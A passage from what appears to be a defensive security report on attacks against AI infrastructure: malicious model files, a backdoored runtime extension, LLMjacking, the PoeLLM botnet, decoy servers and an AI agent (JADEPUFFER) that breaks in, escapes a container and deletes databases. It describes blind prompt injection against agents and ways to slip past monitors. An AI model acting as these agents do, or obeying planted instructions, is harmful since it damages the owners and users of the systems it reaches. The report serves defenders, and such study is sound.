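ModelShield took a median of 12.3 seconds per model and finished 90% of models within 35.5 seconds. The static scanners' medians ranged from 0.06 to 2.5 seconds. Ali and Case calculate that one copy of ModelShield can process about 4,856 models a day. At that rate, one copy would need about 430 days to scan the 2.1 million models that Digregorio and colleagues counted on Hugging Face in 2025, and 43 copies would need about ten days. A large platform could run that many copies, and scanning would barely slow down a company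 that downloads a few models a week.

Large files are a bigger obstacle. ModelShield's tests excluded files over 5 gigabytes, but a language model with seven billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes when stored in one file at two bytes per parameter. RE-MOAT's scan of Hugging Face accepted files up to 16 gibibytes (about 17 gigabytes).

RE-MOAT also needs an analyst's time. Digregorio and colleagues estimate that checking one unfamiliar action takes ten minutes to three hours, and adding a framework takes an experienced analyst one to two working days. Their lists worked unchanged on several versions of the same frameworks, but a major update could still cause false alarms.

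Both teams recommend using static and dynamic scanning together. A static scan can quickly reject known attacks and may find code that would stay inactive during a dynamic scan. Defenders could then run the slower dynamic scan only on formats that can run code.

### Code that waits for production

A dynamic test lasts seconds or minutes and uses invented input, so it can miss code that waits for a certain date, a particular question or a package found only on the victim's servers. A file might also detect that it is being tested and behave normally. Digregorio and colleagues built no defence against this into RE-MOAT, and said they knew of no model files that did it. Attackers will have more reason to make such files if dynamic scanning becomes common.

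Testing inference as well as loading would catch more malicious models. Ali and Case classify 19 of their 41 malicious models as acting after loading, but their trace shows that one of the 19, the fake Qwen2 model, ran its command while the framework was loading it.

A server could also enforce a list of permitted actions in production. If a model doesn't require outside connections, the server can block them, even months after the test. RE-MOAT is too slow for this because it pauses the program at each system call. Digregorio and colleagues suggest using a faster method, such as eBPF, in a production version.

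### Malicious code outside the model file

Even a perfect scan of a model file would miss an attack in the software that trains or runs the model. Runtimes, the programs that carry out a model's calculations, accept third-party extensions so that models can run efficiently on different chips. In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) built a malicious extension for the widely used ONNX Runtime that reads and changes a model's numbers during training.

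In tests on image classifiers, the extension needed only one poisoned training example to plant a hidden trigger that worked more than 97% of the time. It could also hide a company's confidential training settings in the weights of the finished model. Both attacks need a partner outside the company to supply the poisoned example or extract the settings.

The extension doesn't open network connections or start other programs, so a monitor that looks for those actions won't detect it. An audit of the training data doesn't cover the runtime, and the finished model may contain nothing but weights in a safe format. Rahaman and colleagues ran five malware scanners on the extension, and none flagged it. This is weak evidence of stealth, since public scanning rules don't yet cover such extensions. The tools they used to look for hidden triggers in the trained models also found nothing, which is more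 worrying.

This was a laboratory demonstration, and the victim would first have to install the extension. A team can reduce the risk by approving extensions before use and checking training machines for unapproved ones. A digital signature on the package can show who published the extension and that nobody has altered it since, but not what the extension does to a model during training.

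## What do network, cloud and graphics-processor records reveal?

An intruder who controls a machine can often stop its sensors and edit its logs. Network equipment, Kubernetes, the cloud provider and the model provider keep separate records that the intruder usually can't reach from that machine. These records also cover machines without sensors. But they contain much less detail about what programs do, so each exposes only some kinds of attack.

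### Name lookups and outbound connections

Before a program connects to a named site, it normally looks up the site's numeric address through a name server, which can log which machine looked up which name. Routers and cloud networks can produce flow records, which list the addresses and ports at both ends of a connection, its duration and the number of bytes sent each way. Flow records don't include the content of the traffic, so encryption has little effect on them. A miner can encrypt its traffic to a mining pool, but the lookup and the repeated connections usually remain visible.

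The same records can reveal stolen data leaving a machine. In the LiteLLM package attack of March 2026, infected machines sent their keys to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own. A daily list of domains each server had looked up for the first time would have included it. On a research machine, that list would also include every new dataset host and package mirror, so it is more useful for a gateway, which mostly contacts the same few model providers and its own database.

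A connection with no name-server lookup before it can be a sign of intrusion, because a malicious program can skip the lookup by connecting straight to a numeric address. Some legitimate software does this too, mostly inside the owner's own network.

Intruders can also hide their traffic among requests to language models. Akamai, which sells network and security services, found malware that blended its traffic into ordinary model requests. Akamai also cites SesameOp, a backdoor that received commands through OpenAI's genuine interface, so checking the destination would not have exposed it. Checking the source works better if the owner sends all model requests through one gateway, because any other machine that contacts a model provider directly is then suspicious.

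### The gateway that started mining

On 12 June 2026, Darktrace, which sells network monitoring, noticed cryptocurrency-mining traffic from a customer's rented Amazon machine. The machine was named LiteLLM-Proxy, and its cloud role let it use Amazon Bedrock, which sells access to models from several developers. KBI.Media's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface* reprints Darktrace's account.

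| Stage | What Darktrace observed | What it could not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Many brief connections to the SSH port, mostly from one address | Whether any login succeeded |
| Download | 3.42 megabytes from an address that appeared to host the XMRig miner | How the miner was started |
| Mining | Repeated encrypted connections to a mining pool, beginning minutes later | Whether the earlier SSH activity had led to it |
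| The next day | Suspicious requests to Amazon from another identity | Whether the same intruder sent them |

The pool connections used the normal port for encrypted web traffic, and any one of them might have looked harmless. Darktrace flagged them because of their destination, their number and the lack of similar earlier activity. Its analysts reviewed the alert and told the customer.

The SSH port was open to the whole internet, and the brief connections were consistent with password guessing. The machine's login records might have shown whether a guess succeeded, but Darktrace had no logs from the machine itself. It also found no evidence that the intruder had used a published LiteLLM flaw, so the gateway software may not have been involved in the break-in.

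It is also unclear whether the intruder took the machine's Bedrock credentials. Programs get these from the metadata service, and Amazon's flow logs don't record calls to that service. On 13 June someone used another identity's long-term access key to try to list Bedrock's models and call one, but both attempts failed. The same identity also tried to create a new user with a meaningless-looking name. The key can't have come from the metadata service, which issues temporary credentials. It might have been stored on the machine, and shutting down the miner would not have cancelled it.

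### PoeLLM and the limits of blocklists

Darktrace's alert depended partly on recognising a known mining pool. Many defenders also use lists to block addresses that others have reported as malicious. These lists work poorly against PoeLLM, malware that had infected more than 3,400 servers by October 2026. Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the network operator Lumen, discovered the malware.

An infected machine downloads a poem from GitHub and takes four words from fixed places in it. A dictionary inside the malware turns each word into a number (for example, "driver" becomes 92), and the four numbers form the address of the current control server. The operator can therefore move every infected machine to a new server by editing the poem. Antipov (2026), in *Поэзия*, reports 11 changes since 13 April, each to a new address, or about one every 16 days up to Lumen's report on 7 October.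 At that rate, a blocklist that took two weeks to add an address would have protected its users for only a couple of days before the next change.

Lumen's Ryan English told Kapko (2026), in *PoeLLM malware has assembled a sweeping botnet*, that many of the control servers never appeared in shared security tools. The operator could also send attacks through infected servers, so blocking one attacking address would leave hundreds of others.

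*Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (Markovic, 2026) reports that, according to Black Lotus Labs, most of the botnet's victims "appear to be running" vulnerable AI services such as LiteLLM and Ollama. Hundreds of others ran the PDF converter Gotenberg or the development tool Gitea. The sample the researchers analysed attacked LiteLLM's function for testing connections to tool servers, which contains the vulnerability CVE-2026-42271.

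Some of PoeLLM's behaviour changed less often than its control address. The main thing its first 900 victims had in common was contact with a Russian mining service, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say*. Infected machines also scanned for new victims, which a gateway normally has no reason to do. Black Lotus Labs found the malware in June, when a compromised security appliance contacted an unfamiliar server and then started scanning.

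Downloading the poem is a weaker signal, because machine learning systems fetch files from GitHub all day. But once researchers have the malware's dictionary, they can decode each new version of the poem and update their blocklists immediately. Decoding the poems also works against a backdoor that reads its server's address from poems on the text-sharing site Pastebin. Anthropic's Claude analysed that backdoor for Rogue Authority's *Poems on Pastebin, miners on Ollama* (2026), which published the word lists. This method would not work on the mining malware that Akamai caught on a decoy model server, because those infected machines communicated with one another rather than through a central server.

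An owner can avoid the problem of outdated blocklists by allowing only approved destinations. This suits a gateway better than a notebook server. However, approving all of GitHub would still let PoeLLM fetch its poem.

### Kubernetes and cloud audit logs

The Kubernetes audit log lists requests to the software that controls a cluster. It can include which account made each request, what it asked for and whether Kubernetes allowed it. These records can expose an intruder who reads stored secrets, opens a shell in a container or starts new containers. On Amazon's and Microsoft's hosted versions of Kubernetes, the owner has to switch the log on.

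The malicious LiteLLM package contained code to start a privileged container on every machine in a cluster, according to the security company Endor Labs. Monitoring agents and the software that manages graphics processors are often installed the same way, so this pattern alone is weak evidence of an intrusion. The account that made the request is more informative, because a model server doesn't normally need to create containers. The Kubernetes audit log would not have helped much with the Kestra intruder, who listed neighbouring containers through the Docker socket, because those requests bypass Kubernetes.

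Cloud audit logs, such as Amazon's CloudTrail, record requests to the cloud provider. They matter most when an intruder uses stolen credentials to order new machines, on which the owner has no sensors. A legitimate training job may also order dozens of machines at once, so an analyst has to check who ordered them, from which address and in which region. Amazon's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign* describes a campaign that used stolen credentials to mine cryptocurrency on Amazon's machines and container service from 2 November 2025. Amazon, which sells GuardDuty, says the product raised a critical alert by combining signals from several kinds of record.

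An intruder can make these logs harder to interpret by switching between identities. Sysdig observed an attack on 28 November 2025 in which an intruder gained administrator rights in under ten minutes and used 19 identities in one Amazon cloud account. A rule that counted each identity's requests separately would have split that activity into 19 counts, some of which might have looked normal.

### Stolen access to paid models

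The same intruder also used Amazon Bedrock at the victim's expense. Security companies call this use of stolen credentials to run commercial models LLMjacking. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes attacks that cost victims hundreds of thousands of dollars. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) reports that some victims faced more than $100,000 in charges in a single day, and that some reached $1 million before they cut off the access. The daily figure is more than twice Sysdig's earlier worst-case estimate of $46,000 for Claude 2.x.

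Thieves usually test a stolen key before using or selling it. In *Beyond valid credentials*, written for the monitoring company Datadog, McCloskey (2026) examines several of their tools. Two platforms looked up the Amazon account a key belonged to, listed the available models and then tried to call several of Anthropic's. Two separate scripts tried Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models, in several regions. In its summary of the research, the Mastodon security account O RLY CYBER (2026) says the test prompt is often just "ping", with the answer limited to four tokens.

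Thieves can test stolen credentials almost immediately. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a decoy server that gave a thief 17 sets of Amazon credentials on 29 August 2026. The thief tried them on Bedrock's cheapest text-generating model within ten seconds.

A four-token answer costs almost nothing, so a spending alert would not catch the test. The order of the requests might. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* looks for a key that lists the models and then successfully calls one within 15 minutes. A developer trying out Bedrock might do the same. The rule also has several gaps:

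- It covers only long-term keys, so it would miss temporary credentials stolen from the metadata service.
- A thief who already knows the name of a model can skip the listing.
- Both requests have to succeed, so the failed attempts in the Darktrace case would not have matched.

Prowler's check *No potential LLM jacking activity detected in CloudTrail* flags any identity that makes unusually many kinds of model-related requests. It is better suited to catching a thief who is testing stolen credentials than one who later calls the same model thousands of times.

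Later use can show up as requests from new regions, for new models or at unusual hours. Amazon's event history covers one region at a time, so an owner who normally works in Virginia has to check Tokyo's history separately and can easily overlook activity there. AWS's *Resource Hijacking* says the history keeps 90 days of management events. A newly enabled model is also worth checking, but Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Access Enabled or Entitlement Granted* warns that machine learning teams routinely enable models. Night-time use may come from a colleague abroad or a scheduled job.

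CloudTrail does not record prompts. Bedrock can store them in a separate log, which the account owner has to switch on. The prompts could reveal that somebody was using a company's account for purposes unrelated to its business. An intruder with enough access could turn this log off, and Elastic's detection rule *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified* checks for such changes. Administrators also make these changes, for example when they move logs to a new store.

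The provider's log is less useful when a thief uses a stolen virtual key to send requests through the victim's gateway, because those requests reach the provider from the gateway's usual address and under its usual identity. Only the gateway's records show which virtual key each request used.

Sudden increases in spending are easier to notice, at least for small customers. A thief who spends $100,000 in a day spends about $4,200 an hour. If the victim normally spends $2,000 a day and has set an alert at twice that amount, the theft would reach the threshold in just under an hour, though the billing data may arrive hours later. At a company that normally spends $200,000 a day, the same theft would not trigger an alert set at twice normal spending. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock High-Frequency Single-Model Inference API Probing*, which counts requests, has the same weakness. Elastic also warns that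 legitimate heavy use will exceed any fixed threshold.

### Load and power on the processors

Requests made with stolen keys run on the model provider's hardware, so the victim's own processors show nothing unusual. Cryptocurrency mining on the victim's machines does affect their graphics processors, which record how busy they are, how much memory programs have taken and how much power the processors draw.

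An alert for any processor that stays above 80% load for an hour would detect a miner running at full speed on a model server that is quiet at night. On a training cluster that runs at 95% load for days, legitimate jobs would trigger it constantly, and the owner would soon raise the limit or turn the alert off. A miner on that cluster would also barely change the total load, because it would take processor time from the training job and slow that job down.

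The owner of a busy cluster can compare its load with the work it is supposed to be doing. If a processor is drawing 400 watts and the scheduler has given it no job, another program is probably using it. If a training run normally completes 1,000 steps an hour and now completes 700 at the same load, another program may be using some of the capacity. A hardware fault or a change to the training code could also explain the slowdown.

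In one case, such a comparison helped Oligo find a hidden miner on a Ray cluster whose dashboard showed the graphics processors as idle. But Oligo was already investigating the campaign, so the case gives no detection rate or false alarm rate for routine monitoring. The attackers also capped their use of the main processors at 60%, which could have kept them below an 80% limit.

Graphics-processor readings can miss mining, because XMRig, which appears in the Kestra, Darktrace and PoeLLM cases, usually mines on a computer's main processor. The readings also can't distinguish an owner's questions to an Ollama server from a stranger's, because both produce the same kind of load. An intruder with administrator rights may be able to falsify the readings, since they normally pass through software on the machine. Power readings from the server's separate management chip or from the rack's power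 supply are harder to alter.

### Slowing down the theft of weights

Network controls can also give defenders more time to respond. The weights of a large model are so large that limiting outbound traffic can make them much slower to steal. Anthropic described such a limit in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its announcement of stronger security for its most capable models. It said its controls were preliminary but could block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggested that someone was copying weights. It expected eventually to lower the limits enough that even an intruder who had seriously compromised its systems would struggle to copy the weights before being detected.

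The time needed to send data is its size in bits divided by the permitted rate. Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits, so sending it at 10 megabits a second takes 1.6 million seconds, or about 18.5 days.

| Data | At 10 megabits a second | At 1 gigabit a second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 terabytes of weights | 18.5 days | 4.4 hours |
| The same weights compressed to a quarter of the size | 4.6 days | 1.1 hours |
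| A model with seven billion parameters (14 gigabytes) | 3.1 hours | 1.9 minutes |

The limit helps only if somebody notices the transfer before it ends. An intruder who stays below the limit won't cause a sudden jump in traffic, so defenders also need to add up the data sent to each destination over days or weeks. The limit also has to apply to the combined traffic on all routes out. If ten machines could each send 10 megabits a second, an intruder using all of them could copy the 2 terabytes in less than two days. An intruder with the right cloud credentials might avoid the limit by copying the weights directly from cloud storage.

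A low bandwidth limit is practical on a server that sends only text. Ten megabits a second is enough for about 300,000 tokens a second at four bytes each, although the formatting around each piece of an answer reduces that number. Servers that produce images or video need much more. The owner also sometimes has to move weights between data centres, which requires a separate, approved route with a higher limit.

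Bandwidth limits do not protect credentials, because even at 10 megabits a second, a 100-byte provider key leaves the network in less than a millisecond.

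## What have decoy servers shown, and how far can they be trusted?

Much of the public evidence about attacks on Langflow comes from decoy servers, which have no legitimate users. In 2025 and 2026, several teams ran decoys that posed as AI gateways, model-serving software and workflow tools and recorded hundreds of thousands of requests. Most of the requests did no damage, so the totals are easy to misread.

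### Building a decoy AI server

A stranger who finds an Ollama server can ask for its version, list its models or send it a prompt, so a decoy needs a believable reply to each. One way to do this is to install the real software, flaws included, and let intruders use it, as VulnCheck did with Langflow. The owner can then observe what intruders do after they get in, but the intruders may also use the machine against other people. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes an intruder who used a Langflow server, apparently a decoy, in an attack on a real production database.

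The alternative is a program that only imitates the software. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) describes one built at the University of Luxembourg that poses as 14 services on one server. Nine are programs that organisations run themselves, such as Ollama, vLLM, LiteLLM and Jupyter, which attackers find by scanning. The other five are online services, including the interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which an attacker would normally use with a stolen key.

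InferD picks each reply from a set written in advance. It has 40 to 60 replies for prompts and 15 to 20 for lists of models, and it varies details such as token counts so that two replies are rarely identical. When a request would make a real server run a command or fetch a web address, InferD only records the request. The kernel also blocks any new outbound connection from the decoy, so a bug can't turn it into a relay for attacks.

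Hammouchi and Lenzini also warn of a mistake that could ruin such a study without anyone noticing. Standard container networking replaces each visitor's address with the container gateway's, so the log looks complete but lists the same address for every attack. InferD avoids this by connecting its container directly to the host machine's network.

### Fixed replies or a real model?

Hammouchi and Lenzini chose not to have InferD pass prompts to a real language model, for four reasons. A model costs money to run. Its response times vary, and an attacker can measure them. It may answer the same prompt differently each time, which makes an attack hard to reproduce for analysis. Attackers could also jailbreak the model or use it for their own tasks, so the decoy would give many of them the working model they want.

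The point about response times is the weakest, because a real AI server also takes seconds to answer, and its response times vary. InferD's stock replies arrive within milliseconds, which Hammouchi and Lenzini acknowledge gives the decoy away. However, a decoy can fake the delay without running a model. Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *OllamaDrama*, timed a real Ollama server and built similar delays into their decoy, Ollure. Ollure takes two to three seconds to answer a prompt, nearly a minute longer if the model is supposedly not in memory, and about eight and a half minutes to "download" a model with eight billion parameters.

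Decoys that send fixed replies also can't solve problems. Hammouchi and Lenzini expect only a small, sophisticated minority of visitors to test for this, but Ollure's records cast doubt on that. Of the roughly 56,000 requests that asked Ollure to run a model, nearly 32,000 contained simple arithmetic, such as "What is 7 multiplied by 8?" Some senders may never have checked the answer, but any who did would have recognised a stock reply at once. The more responsive version of Ollure works out simple sums and repeats words on request, so it passes the most common tests without running a model.

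Making decoys more responsive seems to make little difference to mass scanning. Elzer and colleagues ran two basic decoys and two responsive ones. Visitors came back to the responsive decoys in 69% of cases and to the basic ones in 63%.

The difference is much larger when the attacker is an AI agent. In *Honeyval*, Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues (2026) set hacking agents against imitations of 16 web applications and told them to leave if they suspected a decoy. The agents sent an average of 78.5 requests to model-backed decoys and 30.7 to decoys with fixed rules. They recognised the model-backed decoys in about a quarter of runs, and the rule-based ones far more often. On average, the agents cost 3.5 times as much to run as the model-backed decoys, which weakens the objection about cost. This cost ratio doesn't apply to a simple scanner, which can send "hi" thousands of times for almost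 nothing while the decoy's operator pays for every answer.

The decoys' models took 3.3 to 13.7 seconds to reply, depending on the model, and the agents often cited slow replies as a reason for suspicion. Such delays are unusual for an ordinary web application but normal for a language model, so a model-backed decoy might do even better when it imitates an AI server. *Honeyval* didn't test this. Fixed replies are cheaper and safer for counting scans, but an owner who wants to keep an AI agent busy long enough to study it has more reason to use a real model, provided that strangers can't use it for their own work.

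### The questions that find open models

GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, recorded 91,403 sessions on decoy Ollama servers between October 2025 and January 2026. Two IP addresses produced 80,469 of them in eleven days. Whoever used those addresses was looking for servers that would pass requests on to commercial models, and tried more than 70 models from developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

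The test prompts were harmless. The most common were "hi" (received 32,716 times) and "How many states are there in the United States?" (27,778 times). Others asked for the date, the model's name or the number of r's in "strawberry". GreyNoise thinks the sender wanted to find out, without setting off an alarm, which model answered. It attributes the campaign to a professional attacker because the same two addresses had previously been used in attempts to exploit more than 200 other flaws.

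Stevens (2026) also found the question about states in decoy logs, and described it in *How many states are there in the United States?*, published by the SANS Internet Storm Center. Stevens concluded that the senders wanted open models to use and did not necessarily plan to exploit the servers. Thousands of copies of this question are a useful warning sign for the owner of a working gateway, but a single "hi" is not, since real users type it too.

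In a second campaign, senders using 62 source addresses in 27 countries tried to make the decoys fetch a model from an outside server that would record the connection. The same technical fingerprint appeared in 99% of the attacks, which pointed to a common tool. Because this kind of callback is a standard research technique, GreyNoise concluded that these senders, unlike those in the first campaign, were "probably security researchers or bug bounty hunters" (people who look for flaws in return for rewards). But a callback alone isn't enough to tell researchers from attackers, because the RAGFlow intruder also began with a callback to a testing service and ran code on the server several days later.

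Zenity Labs, the research team of a company that sells security for AI agents, faced the same problem of telling attackers from researchers. Between February and June 2026, its decoys received about 60,000 requests that only checked whether a server was working or which version it ran. Zenity acknowledges that researchers send such requests too, but suspects a malicious campaign because of the volume and because security services had already flagged nine of the ten busiest addresses. Neither reason is conclusive, since researchers also scan in bulk and an address can be flagged simply for scanning.

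### Attacks on tool servers and agents

Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, published in August 2026, describes how attackers ran code on LiteLLM decoys by abusing the function for testing a connection to a tool server. Their script downloaded and started a miner, then sent the reply a genuine tool server would give, so the test appeared to succeed. It also deleted the miner's folder while the miner kept running in memory. A later search of the disk would have found little, but a record of process starts would have shown the LiteLLM gateway launching Python.

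InferD's imitation of LiteLLM received 601 requests from three addresses, all aimed at the same function. Hammouchi and Lenzini say that the attack matched no single known flaw at the time, although CVE-2026-42271, which affects this function, had been public since April. The requests carried a program designed to search for about 80 named secrets, read configuration files and obtain cloud credentials. Three days after the first version, a longer one arrived that also covered Microsoft's cloud and Kubernetes. InferD never ran either version, so the evidence is about what the program would have done on a real gateway.

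Wiz found attackers returning their results inside the description of a made-up tool, as did Hammouchi and Lenzini. The data leaves in the reply to the attacker's own request, so no new outbound connection is needed, and a monitor that looks only for unfamiliar destinations would miss the theft. To detect it, the owner would have to inspect the gateway's replies or notice the new Python process.

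Other attacks in the Wiz study seem to have targeted AI agents. On decoys running LangChain, Flowise, Open WebUI and Node-RED, Wiz saw commands that looked up a domain controlled by the attacker. Wiz believes the attackers had sent text instructing each agent to run this first command, a method it calls blind prompt injection. The attacker could tell from the lookup that the command had run, even if the agent's answer revealed nothing. Later commands fetched a script from Pastebin, and the successful sessions ended with the XMRig miner.

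Wiz did not capture that text, so the prompt it published is a reconstruction based on the programs that ran and on known injection methods. Wiz observed the commands and the miner but inferred that an agent had obeyed planted instructions. The attacker could have run the commands without an agent on at least one of the products, because Node-RED workflows can run system commands directly. Sekoia, another security company, found some evidence that attackers are interested in agents. One attacker stole credentials from its Flowise decoy and then tried to misuse the decoy's AI agent.

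Wiz also found signs that attackers knew the software well. On LiteLLM, they tried to read the master key using the name of the variable that holds it while the gateway runs, and they checked the usual locations of LiteLLM's settings. The command Wiz published starts a separate Python process with its own memory, so it may not have obtained the running gateway's key. On a Langflow decoy, an attacker put a miner in a folder called ".claude", the name Anthropic's coding tool uses for its settings folder. An administrator might well overlook that folder on an AI server. Wiz doesn't report how many decoys it ran or how often it saw each kind of attack, so its study can't show how common these methods are.

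The attacks on Ollure were more varied, but they made up a small part of its traffic. Some visitors asked it to download a "model" whose name was the path to a file of cloud credentials or SSH keys. Others tried to hide mining code in the definition of a new model, or to create a model that would ask its users for Bitcoin. The decoys received only 121 requests to create models in 84 days.

### What the totals leave out

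*What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) reports the largest total, from decoys run by the fraud-detection company Vectoral. Only about 6% of the addresses that contacted the decoys sent a request for a model to generate anything.

| Study | Decoys and period | Recorded | Main pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| GreyNoise | Ollama decoys, October 2025 to January 2026 | 91,403 sessions | Two addresses produced 88% |
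| Hammouchi and Lenzini | One server, eight weeks from May to July 2026 | 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses | 71% of addresses sent one request |
| Elzer and colleagues | Four decoys, 84 days from June to September 2026 | 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses | 79% of requests only sought details of the models or server |
| Lenhard | 14 decoys, four weeks from late October 2026 | 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses | About three-quarters of requests took inventory |

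Request totals also depend on details that have little to do with the threat. All four Ollure decoys imitated the same product, yet the busiest received nearly eight times as many requests as the quietest. The two basic decoys received more than twice as many requests as the two responsive ones, from about the same number of addresses, because a few machines kept repeating their requests. One address sent 63,690 requests to a single decoy. Counting addresses instead removes this distortion but can overstate the number of attackers, since one attacker can use many addresses.

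The time before the first attack is more useful to an owner. Vectoral's decoys received their first malicious request within five hours, and InferD's first probes also came within hours. Someone who puts a similar server on the internet without a password should expect the same. But decoys can't show how many organisations have such a server. Suppose attackers reach every open server within a day. The decoy records would look the same whether 1% of 10,000 companies had one, which would put 100 companies in danger, or 20% did, which would put 2,000 in danger.

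Some attacks never reach a decoy. An intruder who wants one company's model weights has no reason to attack an anonymous rented machine. Other attacks need real users. The hook in RAGFlow stole keys as people entered them, so it would have collected none on a decoy. The 86-second breach began when a malicious package arrived in a working container. Hammouchi and Lenzini say that InferD can't observe compromised packages or activity inside a victim's network. Ollure has no neighbouring machines, so its records can't show whether attackers would have moved to one.

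Attackers may also recognise a decoy and leave. The operators of the NadMesh botnet automatically avoid any address where ten or more attempts to install their malware have failed, according to QiAnXin XLab's *NadMesh Botnet Analysis*. Decoys that never run anything are especially easy to detect, since they never send the callback an attacker's command should trigger. The records therefore overrepresent careless attackers. Nobody can correct for this from the records alone, because an attacker who leaves early looks much like a scanner that was never interested.

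### Decoys and planted credentials inside a network

Strangers contact every address on the public internet, but inside an organisation's network an unused machine should receive almost no connections, so even one is worth investigating. *We asked an AI to attack an Active Directory lab* (Schoenhentz, 2026) describes a test by Trapster, which sells decoys. An AI agent attacked a laboratory copy of a company network, and its first scan reached a decoy. The firewall then automatically blocked the agent's address.

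In *Honeyval*, an AI agent recognised Trapster's web decoys in at least 97% of runs, but it also often mistook real applications for decoys. Recognition matters less inside a network, because the alarm goes off on first contact, before the intruder can study the replies. A real network is harder to protect this way than a laboratory, because inventory tools and vulnerability scanners contact every machine. The owner has to exempt them, and an intruder who takes over an exempt machine can scan without setting off the alarm. An intruder who already knows where the model registry is may not scan at all.

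A planted credential can catch an intruder who never touches a decoy server. It is a key or password that no program uses and that gives access to nothing valuable, so any attempt to use it raises an alert. *Honey, I Trapped the Adversary*, an episode of Cisco's podcast Talos Takes, recommends fake credentials as a simple measure that needs little maintenance. On machine learning systems, good places for them include notebooks and the environment settings of gateways, where the intruders in earlier cases looked. For example, an owner could issue a virtual key on a LiteLLM gateway, give it to no application and set an alert for its use. If every machine holds a different key, the alert also shows which machine the key was stolen from.

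A planted key can reveal a theft even when the theft leaves no useful record. If RAGFlow's owner had entered a planted provider key on the settings page, the hook would have sent it to the attacker, and a later attempt to use it would have exposed the theft. But the alert comes after the intruder has copied the planted key, and probably the real ones stored beside it. The owner then has to replace every credential on that machine.

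An owner can't treat an unused planted key as evidence that nobody has broken in. Nobody used InferD's planted credentials in eight weeks, which Hammouchi and Lenzini attribute mainly to the keys not circulating among thieves. Some thieves test stolen keys within seconds, but others may store them for months or sell them.

A decoy's logs can show that intruders reached it, but not whether they also reached other systems on the network. In January 2026 attackers said they had stolen employee and client data from the security company Resecurity. The company replied that they had reached only a decoy filled with synthetic data, where it had logged 188,000 of their requests, but the attackers insisted that the data was real, according to Cyberwarzone's *Resecurity honeypot trap sparks breach debate*. To show that intruders went nowhere else, a company needs records from its real systems.

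## How do attackers use a compromised machine again?

Attackers can exploit a compromised machine again in five ways. The same intruder may come back. They may attack other systems from it, so that the traffic comes from the victim's address. Rival intruders may get in through the same opening and compete for the processors. Someone may sell the machine's computing power or its access to models. Credentials copied from the machine may also work elsewhere, and using them requires no further contact with the machine.

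Real attacks often combine these. An operation that Sysdig named JADEPUFFER involved three: a return to the same server, an attack on another machine, and a stolen database password.

### JADEPUFFER's first attack

JADEPUFFER is an operator that uses an AI agent to carry out attacks. Clark, Sysdig's director of threat research, published the first account on 1 July 2026. The agent entered a Langflow server through CVE-2025-3248, a flaw that let strangers run Python code without logging in. In May 2025, CISA had already listed the flaw as exploited, and updating to Langflow 1.3.0 or later would have fixed it.

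The agent searched the server for model-provider keys, cloud credentials, cryptocurrency wallets and database settings. It copied Langflow's own database, then looked for other services on the internal network. One of these, a file store, still accepted its default password, and the agent downloaded a file of credentials from it. It also created a scheduled task that contacted the attacker's server every 30 minutes.

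The agent's main target was a separate machine on the internet, which ran a MySQL database and Nacos, a service that stores settings for other programs. The agent logged in to the database as administrator and used that access to add an administrator account to Nacos. The first login with the new account failed. Within 31 seconds, the agent sent code that deleted the account and recreated it correctly, and the next login worked.

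The agent then encrypted 1,342 configuration items, deleted the originals, left a ransom note, and then deleted whole databases. The figure of 1,342 comes from the agent's own note. Sysdig reconstructed this part of the attack from code it captured on the Langflow server, not from the database's records.

Paying the ransom would not have helped the victim. The agent's code made a random key, displayed it once and never saved it or sent it to the attacker. The Bitcoin address in the note is a standard example from Bitcoin's documentation, so it may not have been the attacker's. However, the agent included the key in the command it sent to the database. If the database kept a full log of commands, its owner might have found the key there.

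Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, relays an interview in which Clark said that a person still set up the operation, provided its servers and chose the victim.

### The return to the same server

*JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) reports that the agent returned to the same Langflow server after Sysdig published its first account. This second report contains a detection rule dated 15 July, so the agent returned within about two weeks. It used the same flaw and source address as before, so it didn't need the scheduled task it had left behind. Deleting that task without updating Langflow would not have kept the agent out.

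This time the agent tried to install ENCFORGE, a ransomware program that looks for about 180 file types. These include the common formats for model weights and training data, and the indexes for searching documents by meaning. ENCFORGE contains the same contact address as the first ransom note. An imitator could have copied the address from Sysdig's first report, but would gain little by directing victims to someone else's mailbox.

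The agent left out the dot at the start of the program's filename on the attacker's server, which may be why the download failed. The agent then spent about five and a half minutes writing and revising scripts to get around the problem. The scripts used the Docker socket to start a privileged container, from which they would copy the ransomware to the host machine and run it.

Clark calls the result a working escape from the container, but there is no evidence that the second attempt encrypted anything. The final script looks for the ransomware at the same path where the agent had just found nothing. Its last step counts encrypted files, and Clark reports no result from it. Sysdig learned what it knows about ENCFORGE by analysing a copy that its researchers downloaded themselves.

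Clark estimates that rebuilding a company's adapted model would cost $75,000 to $500,000 and warns that an owner often can't restore models that ransomware has encrypted. But an owner with a backup that the ransomware couldn't reach would lose only the work done since the backup was made.

### Was the Langflow server a decoy?

The server was probably a decoy, although Sysdig never says so. Clark's first report says that the agent saved a stolen file "inside the jail", meaning a restricted environment, and that Sysdig logged the file as a captured artifact. The report also describes planted text that the agent read and acted on. Few owners would plant text for an intruder on a working server. The file store with a default password and a file of credentials also looks like bait, though real companies make the same mistake. After the first report, the server still had a flaw that Sysdig was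 telling others to fix.

If the server was a decoy, the case is poor evidence of failed monitoring. Sysdig recorded the intrusion in detail, and the owner presumably left the server vulnerable to attract more attacks. The case then can't show how long an ordinary owner would have taken to notice a connection every 30 minutes. Sysdig describes the database as a real production server, but it doesn't say what monitoring the owner had or when the owner noticed the damage.

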